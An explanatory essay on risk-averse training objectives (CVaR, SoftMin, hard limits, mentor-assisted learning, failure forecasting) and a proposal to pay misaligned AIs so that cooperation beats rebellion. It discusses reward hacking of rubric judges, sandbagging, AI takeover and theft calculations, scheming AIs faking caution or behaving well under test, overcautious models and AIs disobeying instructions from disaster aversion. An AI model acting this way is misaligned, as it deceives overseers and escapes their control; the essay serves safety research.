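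CVaR limits a different kind of exploit. Say all of a model's answers score 5, and it then discovers a trick that scores 100 when it works and still scores 5 when it fails. At α = 0.05, CVaR stays at 5 until the trick works more than 95% of the time, because until then the worst 5% of answers all score 5. If p is the share of answers in which it works, then above that point

CVaR = [5(1 − p) + 100(p − 0.95)] / 0.05

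| How often the trick works | Average score | CVaR, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 52.5 | 5 |
| 95% | 95.25 | 5 |
| 97% | 97.15 | 43 |
| 99% | 99.05 | 81 |
| Always | 100 | 100 |

Above 95% reliability, each extra percentage point adds 19 points to CVaR and less than one point to the average. Training on CVaR doesn't reward a model for taking up an unreliable trick, but it strongly rewards perfecting one that nearly always works. If a failed attempt scored 0 instead of 5, CVaR would discourage the trick at 90% reliability, because the worst 5% of answers would all be failed attempts.

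Unfortunately, the tricks that models learn from rubric judges are often reliable. Yang and colleagues describe how a model could satisfy "well-organized" by opening every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the content. When Wang and colleagues asked their untrained model to produce each planted feature, it managed the favoured words every time and self-praise 95% of the time, but a required format only 66% of the time. Only the format would clearly have been too unreliable to be worth using under CVaR, and training could have made it more reliable.

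The training schedule also matters. Risk-Averse RLHF narrows to the worst answers gradually, so its early steps reward a trick that works only sometimes, much as standard RLHF does. By the time the method trains only on the worst answers, the trick may work reliably.

It also matters whether the developer pools answers or treats each prompt separately. Suppose a trick always works on 90% of prompts, scoring 100, and never works on the rest, where answers score 5. If the developer pools answers across equally common prompts, the worst 5% still score 5, so the trick doesn't raise the score. If the developer calculates CVaR for each prompt and averages the results, the score rises to 90.5.

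A designer can also apply both penalties, with SoftMin within each answer and CVaR across answers. The next table shows the gain from a trick that raises either one score or all three from 5 to 100, at k = 1 and α = 0.05.

| Rule | One score, half of answers | One score, every answer | All scores, half of answers | All scores, every answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the mean | 15.8 | 31.7 | 47.5 | 95 |
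| Average of SoftMin | 0.20 | 0.41 | 47.5 | 95 |
| CVaR of the mean | 0 | 31.7 | 0 | 95 |
| CVaR of SoftMin | 0 | 0.41 | 0 | 95 |

The combined rule protects against the problem in every column except the last, where a fixed habit gets high scores from a shared judge. Improving the judge, or using several judges with different weaknesses, would counter that habit more effectively than changing either coefficient.

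### Objectives that nobody measures

Even perfect judges can't protect an objective missing from the score table. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove that under certain conditions, optimising an incomplete set of objectives eventually makes things arbitrarily bad.

In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, such as accuracy, safety and brevity. The person's utility rises with every attribute. A robot maximises a proxy that depends on only J of these attributes, where J is smaller than L. Resources are limited, and increasing any attribute uses more of them.

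The first theorem is that if the optimisation settles at a final state, every unmeasured attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an unmeasured attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to increase a measured one. That would raise the proxy, so the state couldn't have been final.

The paper gives the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose each starts at 5, for a total utility of 20, and none can fall below zero. If the proxy is revenue plus engagement, the system maximises it by raising both to about 7.07 and letting the other two fall to zero, which reduces total utility to 14.1. Maximising the soft minimum (SoftMin) of revenue and engagement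 instead leads to the same state.

The theorem applies beyond this example to every proxy that is continuous and rises whenever a measured attribute rises, including the mean and SoftMin. A pure minimum doesn't quite qualify, because raising an attribute that isn't the lowest leaves it unchanged, but the robot could spread the freed resources over all the measured attributes and the same argument would hold. CVaR doesn't help either, because the score it gives each outcome leaves out the same attributes.

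#### When the theorem applies

The second theorem concerns how bad things can get. Choose any level of utility, however low. Optimisation eventually takes the person to that level or below if two conditions hold:

- The states that are both feasible and at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, going far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or undesirable.
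- Some unmeasured attribute can fall far enough.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the first condition holds if, for example, utility and cost are both sums over the attributes, each extra unit of an attribute adds less utility relative to its cost than the last, and the cost of an extra unit never falls towards zero.

The model also assumes that the proxy never changes, that the robot optimises it without end, and that giving up any attribute frees resources for the others. An assistant whose accuracy and clarity improve together would not face that trade-off, at least until it had used up the easy improvements. The theorem therefore doesn't establish when in training the harm begins, or that moderate optimisation is harmful.

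Mahmoud and colleagues observed something close to it in practice. In their medical run with the stronger judge, frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they saw the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to errors and other things it should avoid. The link between the rubrics' contents and the decline is only a correlation, and each set-up had just one training run, but the result is what one would expect if longer answers improve on the listed qualities and get worse on the unlisted ones.

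#### Changing the list

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies change either what the robot may affect or what its proxy measures. If the robot leaves every unmeasured attribute unchanged, gains on the proxy are real gains, but it is hard to leave an attribute unchanged without knowing what it is. Alternatively, the person can regularly update the proxy to cover the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. Small steps are then guaranteed to be improvements, provided the robot doesn't waste resources or move faster than the person can react. *RubricArmor* (2026) applies a similar idea to rubrics by repairing their defects before training, and the developer can still use dropout or other safeguards during training.

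The essay *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* argues that an agent can allow for objectives it can't name if its utility is a minimum or soft minimum over everything people care about and it has a probability distribution over how many such things there are. Suppose the recommender thinks there is an even chance of a hidden third attribute, which would fall from 5 to 0 if revenue and engagement rose from 5 to 7.07. Raising them would lower the expected minimum from 5 to about 3.5, so the recommender leaves things as they are.

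Another essay, *bayesianism versus conservatism versus goodhart*, replies in effect that the problem will always remain if key variables are missing. It adds that anyone who takes a minimum over utility functions needs a good reason to expect this to work, and could build any such reason into ordinary probabilities instead. The two essays differ on how much a designer can know about what is missing. In the recommender example, the caution comes entirely from assuming that the change would hurt the hidden attribute. If the system predicted no effect on that attribute, the same soft minimum would favour the change.

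### Errors among the lowest scores

Some errors are accidental and follow no pattern a model could learn. They can still distort training, and both penalties give the most weight to the scores where a mistake matters most.

Suppose an answer deserves 5 on each of three objectives. Two judges always give it 5, and the third gives it 1 or 9 with equal probability. The mean is then 3.67 or 6.33. The minimum is 1 or 5, so the third judge's harsh error lowers it by the full 4 points, while the generous error has no effect. SoftMin at k = 1 is 2.06 or 5.40, which varies more than the mean but less than the minimum. A minimum therefore follows the least reliable judge, as happened in RVPO's corruption test.

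Picking only the top-scoring answer is also fragile. In *Swiss-Knife*, Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026) prove that an arbitrarily small bias in the scores can change which of two nearly tied candidates wins. They instead compare candidates in pairs and discount uncertain scores to limit the effect of a small bias.

#### Corrupted feedback under CVaR

CVaR is vulnerable to errors about the worst outcomes. The Erratic policy scores 10 on 98 answers and −90 on two. If the judge mistakenly gives one of those two a 10, the average rises by one point, from 8 to 9, but CVaR at α = 0.05 rises by 20 points, from −30 to −10. CVaR can magnify an error by a factor of up to 1/α, the same factor by which its imagined adversary may raise any probability.

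Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, work out what this means for an agent that learns from comparisons, some of which an attacker has reversed. Over K episodes with at most C reversed labels, the agent's total shortfall compared with the best policy is at most of the order of

(d/κ) √(K/α) + dC/(κα)

where d is the number of features in the reward, κ reflects how clearly people's choices reveal their preferences, and the formula leaves out smaller terms. Going from α = 1 to α = 0.05 multiplies the first term, the cost of learning from honest labels, by about 4.5. It multiplies the second term, the cost of the reversed labels, by 20. This is an upper limit, so real damage may be smaller.

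Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons on which it has little information, because a false label does the most harm there. The guarantee holds only if the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the agent knows an upper limit on the number of reversed labels. In a small simulation with α = 0.2 and 20 reversed labels in 6,000 episodes, the weighting roughly halved the shortfall, from about 5,400 to 2,650. A version that made no allowance for attack sometimes did even better, but with enough reversed labels its estimates of its own uncertainty were wrong in every trial.

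CVaR is at least more robust under optimisation than value at risk (VaR), the score at the edge of the tail. *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures* (Embrechts, Schied and Wang, 2018) found that optimising VaR generally leads to solutions that aren't robust, while optimising CVaR generally leads to robust ones. A version of Erratic shows how this can happen. If disasters make up 4.9% of answers, VaR at α = 0.05 is 10. If the true share is 5.1%, VaR is −90, while CVaR falls only from −88 to −90. An agent that maximises VaR therefore has a strong incentive to keep the share of disasters just below 5%, where a small error can change the result this much.

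### Rare and enormous errors

Developers usually rely on the drift penalty to keep a model away from answers that the reward model misjudges. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error gets larger.

Suppose the starting model's proxy score exceeds a large number t with probability 1/t². Training then raises the share of such answers to 1/t. They add about t × 1/t = 1 point to the average. The cost in KL divergence is roughly the new share times the logarithm of how much it has grown,

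(1/t) ln[(1/t) / (1/t²)] = (ln t)/t

which is about 0.007 for t = 1,000 and 0.00001 for t = 1,000,000. The model can therefore gain the same point, or any other amount, for almost no drift. If the high scores come from errors, its answers are no better than before. With a light tail, such as a probability of e^(−t), the same change costs about 1 however large t is, so the drift penalty does its job.

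Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the drift penalty raises true quality without bound when quality has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds a similar division. Normally distributed errors cause only a very weak Goodhart effect, while errors with a thicker power-law tail than the goal's can make the proxy and the goal negatively correlated among the highest proxy scores.

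#### Do the penalties help?

Under CVaR, the model can't gain much this way. A policy that changes one answer in a thousand can at most remove that one answer from the worst 5%, and it gets no credit for how high the new score is. To benefit from such high scores under CVaR at α = 0.05, the model would have to score above 1,000 in more than 95% of its answers. This takes a KL divergence of about 13 instead of 0.007, so the drift penalty can work again. The model could still produce a smaller error reliably with a lower KL divergence.

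The mean-variance objective also blocks the rare exploit, because it penalises unusually high scores as well as low ones, which is usually a fault. If other answers score 0, one answer in a thousand with a score of 1,000 adds 1 to the average and about 1,000 to the variance. Even with a penalty of only 0.01 per unit of variance, the objective falls by about 9 points.

SoftMin helps only if the enormous error affects some of the objectives but not all of them. With three equal scores and k = 1, inflating one score raises that answer's SoftMin by at most 0.41, which adds almost nothing to an average over a thousand answers. If a shared judge inflates all three scores for one answer by 1,000, that answer's SoftMin also rises by 1,000, and the average rises by one point, just as it would if the mean were used. Limiting the scores themselves, as RVPO does by standardising them, would prevent this.

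It isn't clear that reward models make heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, the larger with 7 billion parameters, and found scores that were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards, but the best one was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would produce a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They still think future sources of reward could have heavy-tailed errors, because heavy tails are common elsewhere.

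A bounded reward rules the problem out, and rubric scores are bounded because an answer can at most meet every criterion. Yet Yang, Mahmoud and their colleagues found over-optimisation with these scores. The exploits in their experiments were modest and frequent. CVaR rewards such exploits once they are reliable, and SoftMin rewards them when they affect every criterion.

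## Which kind of risk aversion guards against catastrophe?

Some catastrophes are visible in a single answer, some only when many answers are compared, and some do not appear in the score table. Whether a penalty can prevent a catastrophe depends first on which kind it is.

| Structure of the catastrophe | Does a penalty across objectives respond? | Does a penalty across outcomes respond? |
|---|---|---|
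| One vital objective fails every time | Yes, if it uses raw scores | No |
| Everything fails on rare occasions | No | Yes, if α is small enough |
| Separate safeguards fail together | No, and a minimum can encourage it | Yes |
| Nobody scored the harm | No | No |
| The harm never appeared in training | No | No |

### Constant failures and rare ones

Suppose a doctor marks three medical assistants for accuracy, clarity and safety. Lopsided's answers are always accurate and clear but dangerous. Brittle's answers are perfect 99 times out of 100, and the other one fails completely. Sound's answers are mediocre but reliable.

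| Assistant | 99 answers in 100 | The other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | (10, 10, 0) | (10, 10, 0) |
| Brittle | (10, 10, 10) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Sound | (6, 6, 6) | (6, 6, 6) |

| Rule | Lopsided | Brittle | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected mean | 6.67 | 9.9 | 6 |
| Expected minimum | 0 | 9.9 | 6 |
| CVaR of the mean, α = 0.01 | 6.67 | 0 | 6 |
| CVaR of the minimum, α = 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

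The expected minimum rejects Lopsided, but it ranks Brittle first because Brittle's three marks are equal in every answer. CVaR of the mean rejects Brittle, but it ranks Lopsided first because all of Lopsided's answers have the same average. Sound ranks first only under the rule that is risk-averse at both levels.

CVaR prefers Sound to Brittle only when α is below 2.5%. At α = 5%, the worst 5% of Brittle's answers average 8, which is higher than Sound's 6. If Brittle failed once in a million answers, CVaR would prefer Sound only when α was below 2.5 in a million, far smaller than the values researchers have used with language models.

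The penalty across objectives has a different weakness. RVPO's standardising hides any failure that a whole group of answers shares, so RVPO can't detect Lopsided's failure, even though it is the clearest case of what RVPO seems best suited to prevent. A developer could fix this by comparing safety scores with a fixed pass mark.

The plain average doesn't reject Brittle because a zero is only ten points below a perfect mark, which is too small a gap when the failure is a patient's death. If the doctor could give the failed answer −1,000 on every objective, Brittle's average would be −0.1, and even a risk-neutral developer would choose Sound. Marks out of ten and pass-or-fail rubrics can't express such a loss, but risk aversion across outcomes partly compensates for this limit.

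### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose an answer harms the patient only if the dose is wrong and the warning is missing, and each of these happens in 1% of answers. Then one answer in 10,000 does harm if the two failures are independent, but one in 100 does if they always coincide.

If a success scores 10 and a failure scores 0, the expected minimum is 9.9 when the failures coincide and 9.8 when they are independent, so it ranks the more dangerous pattern higher. CVaR of the mean at α = 0.01 ranks them correctly, at 0 and 4.95. The expected maximum does too, at 9.9 and 9.999, because the patient is safe as long as one safeguard works. A developer should therefore take a minimum over things that must all work and a maximum over things that back each other up.

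No choice of formula helps with the last two structures, because the table has no column for an objective that nobody scores and no row for a harm that never occurs in training. A penalty on disagreement between reward estimates can help with unfamiliar situations, as it did for the robot that had never seen lava, but only if the estimates disagree in those situations.

### When there is no next time

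An average treats a bad result as something that later good results can offset. After an irreversible harm, there may be no later results.

Suppose two agents each make 1,000 decisions. The first has no chance of causing a catastrophe in 999 of them and is certain to cause one in the other. The second has a 0.15% chance of causing one in each decision. The first agent has a higher average chance of avoiding catastrophe per decision, 99.9% compared with 99.85%. But it is certain to cause a catastrophe, while the second has about a 22% chance (0.9985¹⁰⁰⁰) of making all 1,000 decisions without causing one.

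Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore have their agent maximise the product of these chances instead of their sum. This is equivalent to maximising the sum of their logarithms, which applies a concave function to each chance before adding. If any chance is zero, the product is zero, however high the others are.

Irreversible harm is thus a reason to combine objectives within each outcome before averaging across outcomes (ESR), with a whole deployment counted as one outcome. The usual argument for averaging first (SER) relies on rewards adding up when the same person uses a policy many times, and they stop adding up after a catastrophe.

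How much a rare failure affects the risk measure depends heavily on the size of the row. If an assistant fails once in a million answers, the failures hardly change CVaR over answers at α = 0.05. But a deployment of a million answers has a 63% chance of containing at least one failure, so if each row is a deployment, even the plain average reflects the danger. Nobody can train on such rows, because each one takes a million answers to produce.

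Guarding against catastrophe does not strictly require risk aversion. If an assistant would otherwise give 1,000 more answers worth 10 points each, an error that ends its use loses about 10,000 points. A risk-neutral agent would also be careful if it counted this full loss instead of mistakenly scoring the error as one bad answer.

### Hard limits

A designer can also refuse to trade safety for anything else by rejecting every policy that breaks a safety requirement and choosing the best of the rest. The standard version is a constrained Markov decision process, in which an agent maximises its reward subject to safety constraints.

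The effect of a safety limit depends on whether it applies to the average or to every answer. Requiring an average safety score of at least 5 rules out Lopsided but not Brittle, which averages 9.9, so Brittle wins. If every answer must score at least 5, only Sound is left. RAD limits the whole distribution of harm, which is stricter than limiting the average if RAD's limit puts enough weight on the worst answers.

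A hard limit can prevent trades that a penalty allows. At k = 1, SoftMin gives Lopsided about 1.10 per answer, so it ranks Lopsided above an assistant that always scores (1, 1, 1). A minimum safety score of 1 would exclude Lopsided.

But limits have drawbacks that a smooth penalty avoids. A policy that is far below the limit may get little guidance on how to improve, which is one reason the threshold agent stalled in the Breakable Bottles task. Safety above the limit earns nothing, so strong optimisation tends to push a policy to the limit, where measurement errors matter most. If a judge overlooks nine unsafe answers in ten, a limit of 0.1% on the measured rate of unsafe answers allows a true rate of 1%. Strict limits are also hard to verify. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below one in a million, a developer needs about three million test answers without a failure.

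Limits and penalties overlap in training, because developers often enforce a limit with a penalty whose weight rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls otherwise.

Some algorithms guarantee that an agent will satisfy safety constraints it doesn't know at the start. Plaut and colleagues point out that the two most relevant to their problem make strong assumptions. The agent must already know a policy that is safe by some margin, observe the safety costs, and periodically return to a starting point. Returning to a starting point is hard to reconcile with irreparable harm, and observing the cost of a catastrophe is of little use once it has happened.

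### Asking for help

Plaut and colleagues drop these assumptions and give the agent a mentor. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks what the mentor would do. It never learns how dangerous an action was. Its regret over T rounds is

(m₁ × m₂ × … × m_T) − (a₁ × a₂ × … × a_T)

where m_t is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round t if the mentor acts, and a_t is the chance given what the agent does. The aim is for both the regret and the share of rounds with a question to approach zero as T grows.

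The agent also needs a way to apply advice to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that if it copies what the mentor did in a similar situation, the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

#### Why this isn't enough on its own

Even with this assumption, an agent that asks for advice in a shrinking share of rounds can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so advice about one section gives no information about another.

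For example, suppose L = 1 and there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions. The agent never asks a question in at least 9,000 sections, so it has to guess there, and it guesses wrong about 450,000 times. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but together they leave the agent with about a 0.001% chance of avoiding catastrophe, which the mentor would have avoided for certain.

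The positive result also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that isn't too complex. Specifically, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension if the situations vary smoothly enough. Both are standard measures of how hard a class is to learn.

The algorithm then keeps a weighted list of candidate policies. It occasionally asks the mentor what to do, at random times, and lowers the weight of candidates that disagree. In other rounds, it picks a candidate according to the weights. If the mentor has taken the candidate's proposed action in a similar situation before, the agent takes it too. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. The weights keep wrong actions infrequent, and asking about unfamiliar situations keeps each wrong action from being very dangerous.

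#### How strong the guarantee is

Under these assumptions, both the regret and the share of rounds with a question go to zero. They may do so very slowly, though. If n numbers describe a situation, and one ignores logarithms, the upper limit on the share of questions shrinks in proportion to

T^(−1/(4n + 2))

Halving this limit takes 64 times as many rounds when n is 1 and about four trillion times as many when n is 10. The algorithm may do better than its limit, but the theorem guarantees little for a system whose situations take thousands of numbers to describe.

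The guarantee is also relative to the mentor. If the mentor is reckless, the agent can be equally reckless and incur no regret. Plaut and colleagues say it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe. Their agent also doesn't try to be useful, and they leave open whether a similar algorithm can earn high reward in a world with irreversible actions.

The same algorithm gives as strong a guarantee for the sum of the chances as for their product, so the safety comes from asking about unfamiliar situations, not from the agent's attitude to risk. This makes the method a better candidate than either penalty for preventing harms that never appeared in training, provided the agent can tell that a situation is unfamiliar.

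### Forecasting failures from small samples

A developer who cannot provide a mentor for every answer would at least want to know how often a system will fail once millions of people use it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates this from far fewer queries than the system will receive.

A test usually records only whether an answer was harmful. Jones and colleagues instead measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model gives a harmful answer to it. A query that produces no harmful answer in one attempt might still produce one in 3,000 attempts. Most of the danger usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the researchers forecast how those probabilities grow as the number of queries rises.

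Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Their method assumes that, for large n,

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−b)

where C and b are positive constants, which they fit to the ten most dangerous test queries. Suppose Q is 0.03% for one query in 100 and 0.25% for one in 1,000. Then −ln Q has fallen from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. Another factor of 0.75 gives 4.5, so the forecast for one query in 10,000 is about 1.1%. For one in 100,000, it is about 3.4%.

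Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on older Claude models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the formula to between 100 and 1,000 queries and forecast the most dangerous query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries.

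Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller test with sampled answers, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the most dangerous query would succeed in more than half of attempts. It also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power and avoiding shutdown. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behaviour in open-ended tasks.

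The forecasts' main assumption is that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. This assumption fails if an attacker adapts to the model, if people start using the model in a new way, or if the model behaves well whenever it suspects a test. The largest forecasts also cover only about a thousand times as many queries as the tests, while a popular model receives billions.

A forecast could help a developer set up a penalty, though it doesn't make a model safer itself. If the forecast failure rate is one answer in 100,000, training on the worst 5% of answers will hardly reduce it. The developer would need something like RePULSe, which trains a second model to find bad answers. Jones and colleagues note that such a search can find failures too rare to matter in practice and can miss others.

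### Making an AI cautious about its own resources

The worst catastrophe that researchers discuss is an AI system deliberately taking control from people. It belongs in the last row of the first table because nobody can safely let a takeover happen in training. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Thornley and MacAskill, proposes a safeguard that concerns the AI's own attitude to resources such as money and computing power, rather than an answer's scores or the total reward in training.

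The proposal is for AI systems that turn out misaligned, which means that they have goals their developers didn't intend. Such a system might rebel because it has nothing to lose. Thornley and MacAskill suggest giving it something to lose by paying it, and training it to value each extra dollar less than the last. Its utility from wealth w, in dollars, would be

u(w) = 1 − exp(−aw)

where a sets how risk-averse it is. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion. It is the exponential utility behind the entropic risk measure, applied to wealth instead of to a score.

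Utility never goes above 1, even with unlimited wealth. If rebellion succeeds with probability p and otherwise leaves the AI with nothing, it is worth at most p. If people pay an AI that cooperates x dollars with probability q, cooperation is worth q(1 − e^(−ax)). The AI therefore prefers to cooperate when

x > −(1/a) ln(1 − p/q)

With a = 0.01, p = 0.5 and q = 0.51, this comes to just over $393. The AI therefore prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of unlimited wealth. If it discounts future money by 10% a year, $394 is worth the same as a wage of about 10 cents a day. By contrast, a risk-neutral AI with a 50% chance of taking over would want more than half the universe's resources.

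#### Too little caution and too much

A very cautious AI would have no interest in rebellion but might steal small sums, for example if it could steal $10 with a 99% chance of success.

| Value of a | Cooperate: 51% chance of $394 | Rebel: 50% chance of unlimited wealth | Steal: 99% chance of $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.0002 | 0.5 | 0.00001 |
| 0.01 | 0.5001 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.5 | 0.63 |

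The AI cooperates at a = 0.01 but steals once a is above about 0.07. At a = 0.000001, it would rebel if offered $394, but an offer of about $3.94 million would prevent this. That is a wage of roughly $1,000 a day, which Forethought considers affordable for a highly capable system. There is therefore much more room for error toward too little caution than toward too much.

The plan fails if the AI is at least as sure of a successful rebellion as it is of getting paid. If it thinks rebellion has a 96% chance of success and payment has a 95% chance, no offer is large enough. Thornley and MacAskill accept that this could happen with extremely powerful systems. They hope that earlier, weaker systems will have done enough safety research to help align their successors.

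#### Would such an AI be useful?

A company might want an AI that is cautious about its own money but risk-neutral about the company's. Thornley and MacAskill compare this to hedge funds, which design bonuses so that cautious traders will take risks with the fund's money.

The payments can cancel out the curve in the utility function. Suppose the AI's work gets a score s between 0 and 1, and the company pays −100 ln(1 − s) dollars. With a = 0.01, the AI's utility equals s. A score of 0.1 earns about $11, 0.5 earns $69 and 0.9 earns $230. The AI is indifferent between a certain score of 0.5 and a coin flip between 0.1 and 0.9, as an agent that was risk-neutral about the score would be.

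Payment could also discourage sandbagging (deliberately doing poor work). Suppose solving a safety problem would lower a misaligned AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. Forethought calculates that a risk-neutral AI would want almost 2% of the universe in return, while the risk-averse one would do it for $1.99.

#### Current models and training experiments

Some current models are already slightly risk-averse. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 gave up about 5% of a gamble's expected value for certainty at the lowest stakes, rising to roughly 15% at $10 million. For comparison, an AI with a = 0.01 would exchange an even chance of $10 million for a certain $70, giving up more than 99.99%. Ordinary safety training may be one cause of the caution in current models. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 language models in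 *AI as Decision-Maker* and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made models more risk-averse. They warn that this training can also discourage worthwhile risks.

Forethought suggests several ways to train the stronger kind of caution. Developers could write it into the document that describes how a model should behave, or train the model on hypothetical choices. They could offer it real gambles and let it spend its winnings, subject to vetting. They could also leave the reward in ordinary training unchanged and pay the AI by a formula like the one above, so that maximising reward also maximises this utility. With the exponential, the right choice between gambles doesn't depend on how much money the AI already has, so a trainer can grade the choice without knowing that amount.

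Risk aversion has to be trained with small sums, but the choice that matters involves enormous ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether the caution carries over. They trained Qwen3-8B on low-stakes gambles and then offered it hypothetical gambles with astronomically large prizes. Before training, it chose the safe option, which stands for cooperating, about 2% of the time. Fine-tuning on worked examples raised this to around 70%, and two other methods reached 52% and 39%. The improvement is large, but the researchers acknowledge that a safeguard that fails in about three cases out of ten is not reliable.

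Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, instead wrote a first-person account of an agent with a = 0.01. They gave it to a frozen copy of a model as a prompt and trained a second copy to answer open-ended questions the same way without the prompt. They then tested the models on gambles in new formats, for instance with words in place of numerical probabilities. Two character-trained Qwen models made the intended choice in 90% and 95% of cases, compared with 46–57% for models trained on gambles in the original format. With two Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better. The larger Gemma model was also too cautious on every question designed to check its degree of risk aversion, and all four models became more likely to prefer immediate rewards.

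Thornley is an author of both papers, so an independent replication would be valuable. The models were also small compared with leading systems, and they only answered questions about imaginary money. A model pretending to be risk-averse could have given the same answers.

#### Objections

A risk-averse AI has a strong reason to prevent disasters, so it might take over to prevent one. Forethought responds with an example in which an AI faces a 20% chance of a disaster equivalent to losing $2,000 unless it takes control. Rebelling has a 50% chance of success, so it cuts the risk to 10%. If the AI cooperates, the risk stays at 20%, but it has a 51% chance of having $394 to offset part of the loss, which leaves a 9.8% chance of facing the disaster with nothing. The AI cares almost as much about softening a disaster as about preventing it, so it still narrowly prefers to cooperate. The argument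 only works if a small payment would help during a disaster, which wouldn't be true for every goal an AI might have.

The same aversion to disaster could make the AI disobey instructions. If an instruction would raise a very small risk of disaster a thousandfold, the AI would obey only if it were more than 99.9% sure of receiving and spending its payment during the disaster. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against combining this kind of risk aversion with a goal such as maximising human welfare. They think this risk aversion fits better with the goal of following instructions within constraints, which is how they loosely describe the aims of Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec.

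Critics also worry that outsiders could bribe such an AI as cheaply as its developer can. Thornley and MacAskill reply that the AI would care more about whether an offer is credible than about its size. It would turn down a 50% chance of the whole universe from a stranger for a 51% chance of $394 from its developer. This protects the developer only while the AI trusts the developer more than the stranger.

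Safety research raises a harder problem because people may not be able to tell good work from bad. If an AI is paid when people accept its plan, it has a reason to propose whatever they will like. One proposal is to pay the AI a basic wage for following instructions, even if people reject the plan, and add a bonus if they approve of the work years later. However, an AI with this utility function has little reason to take risks for a bonus. With a = 0.01 and a secure wage worth $800, it wouldn't accept even a 0.04% chance of losing that wage for an unlimited bonus. If honest work might look suspicious, the AI would probably do conventional work instead.

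One critic prefers risk-averse AIs to risk-neutral ones on balance, but sees an advantage in AIs that are willing to gamble. The critic argues that an early takeover attempt would probably fail and would convince people of the danger more effectively than a deal in a laboratory. The reply is that getting this warning means accepting a real chance that the attempt succeeds, and that payments can expose bad goals more safely. For instance, anyone with access to the AI could give it $100, tell it to donate the money to a particular charity, and see whether it spends the money on something else.

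Other critics doubt that an AI would still be risk-averse if its training had otherwise gone wrong. A scheming AI could fake caution as easily as good intentions, or it might be so cautious that it never accepted a deal. Thornley and MacAskill think that risk aversion is simpler to teach than good values and easier to reward correctly, so an AI might learn it before it could scheme. That is plausible but untested, because researchers have so far experimented only on models with no known plans to deceive them.
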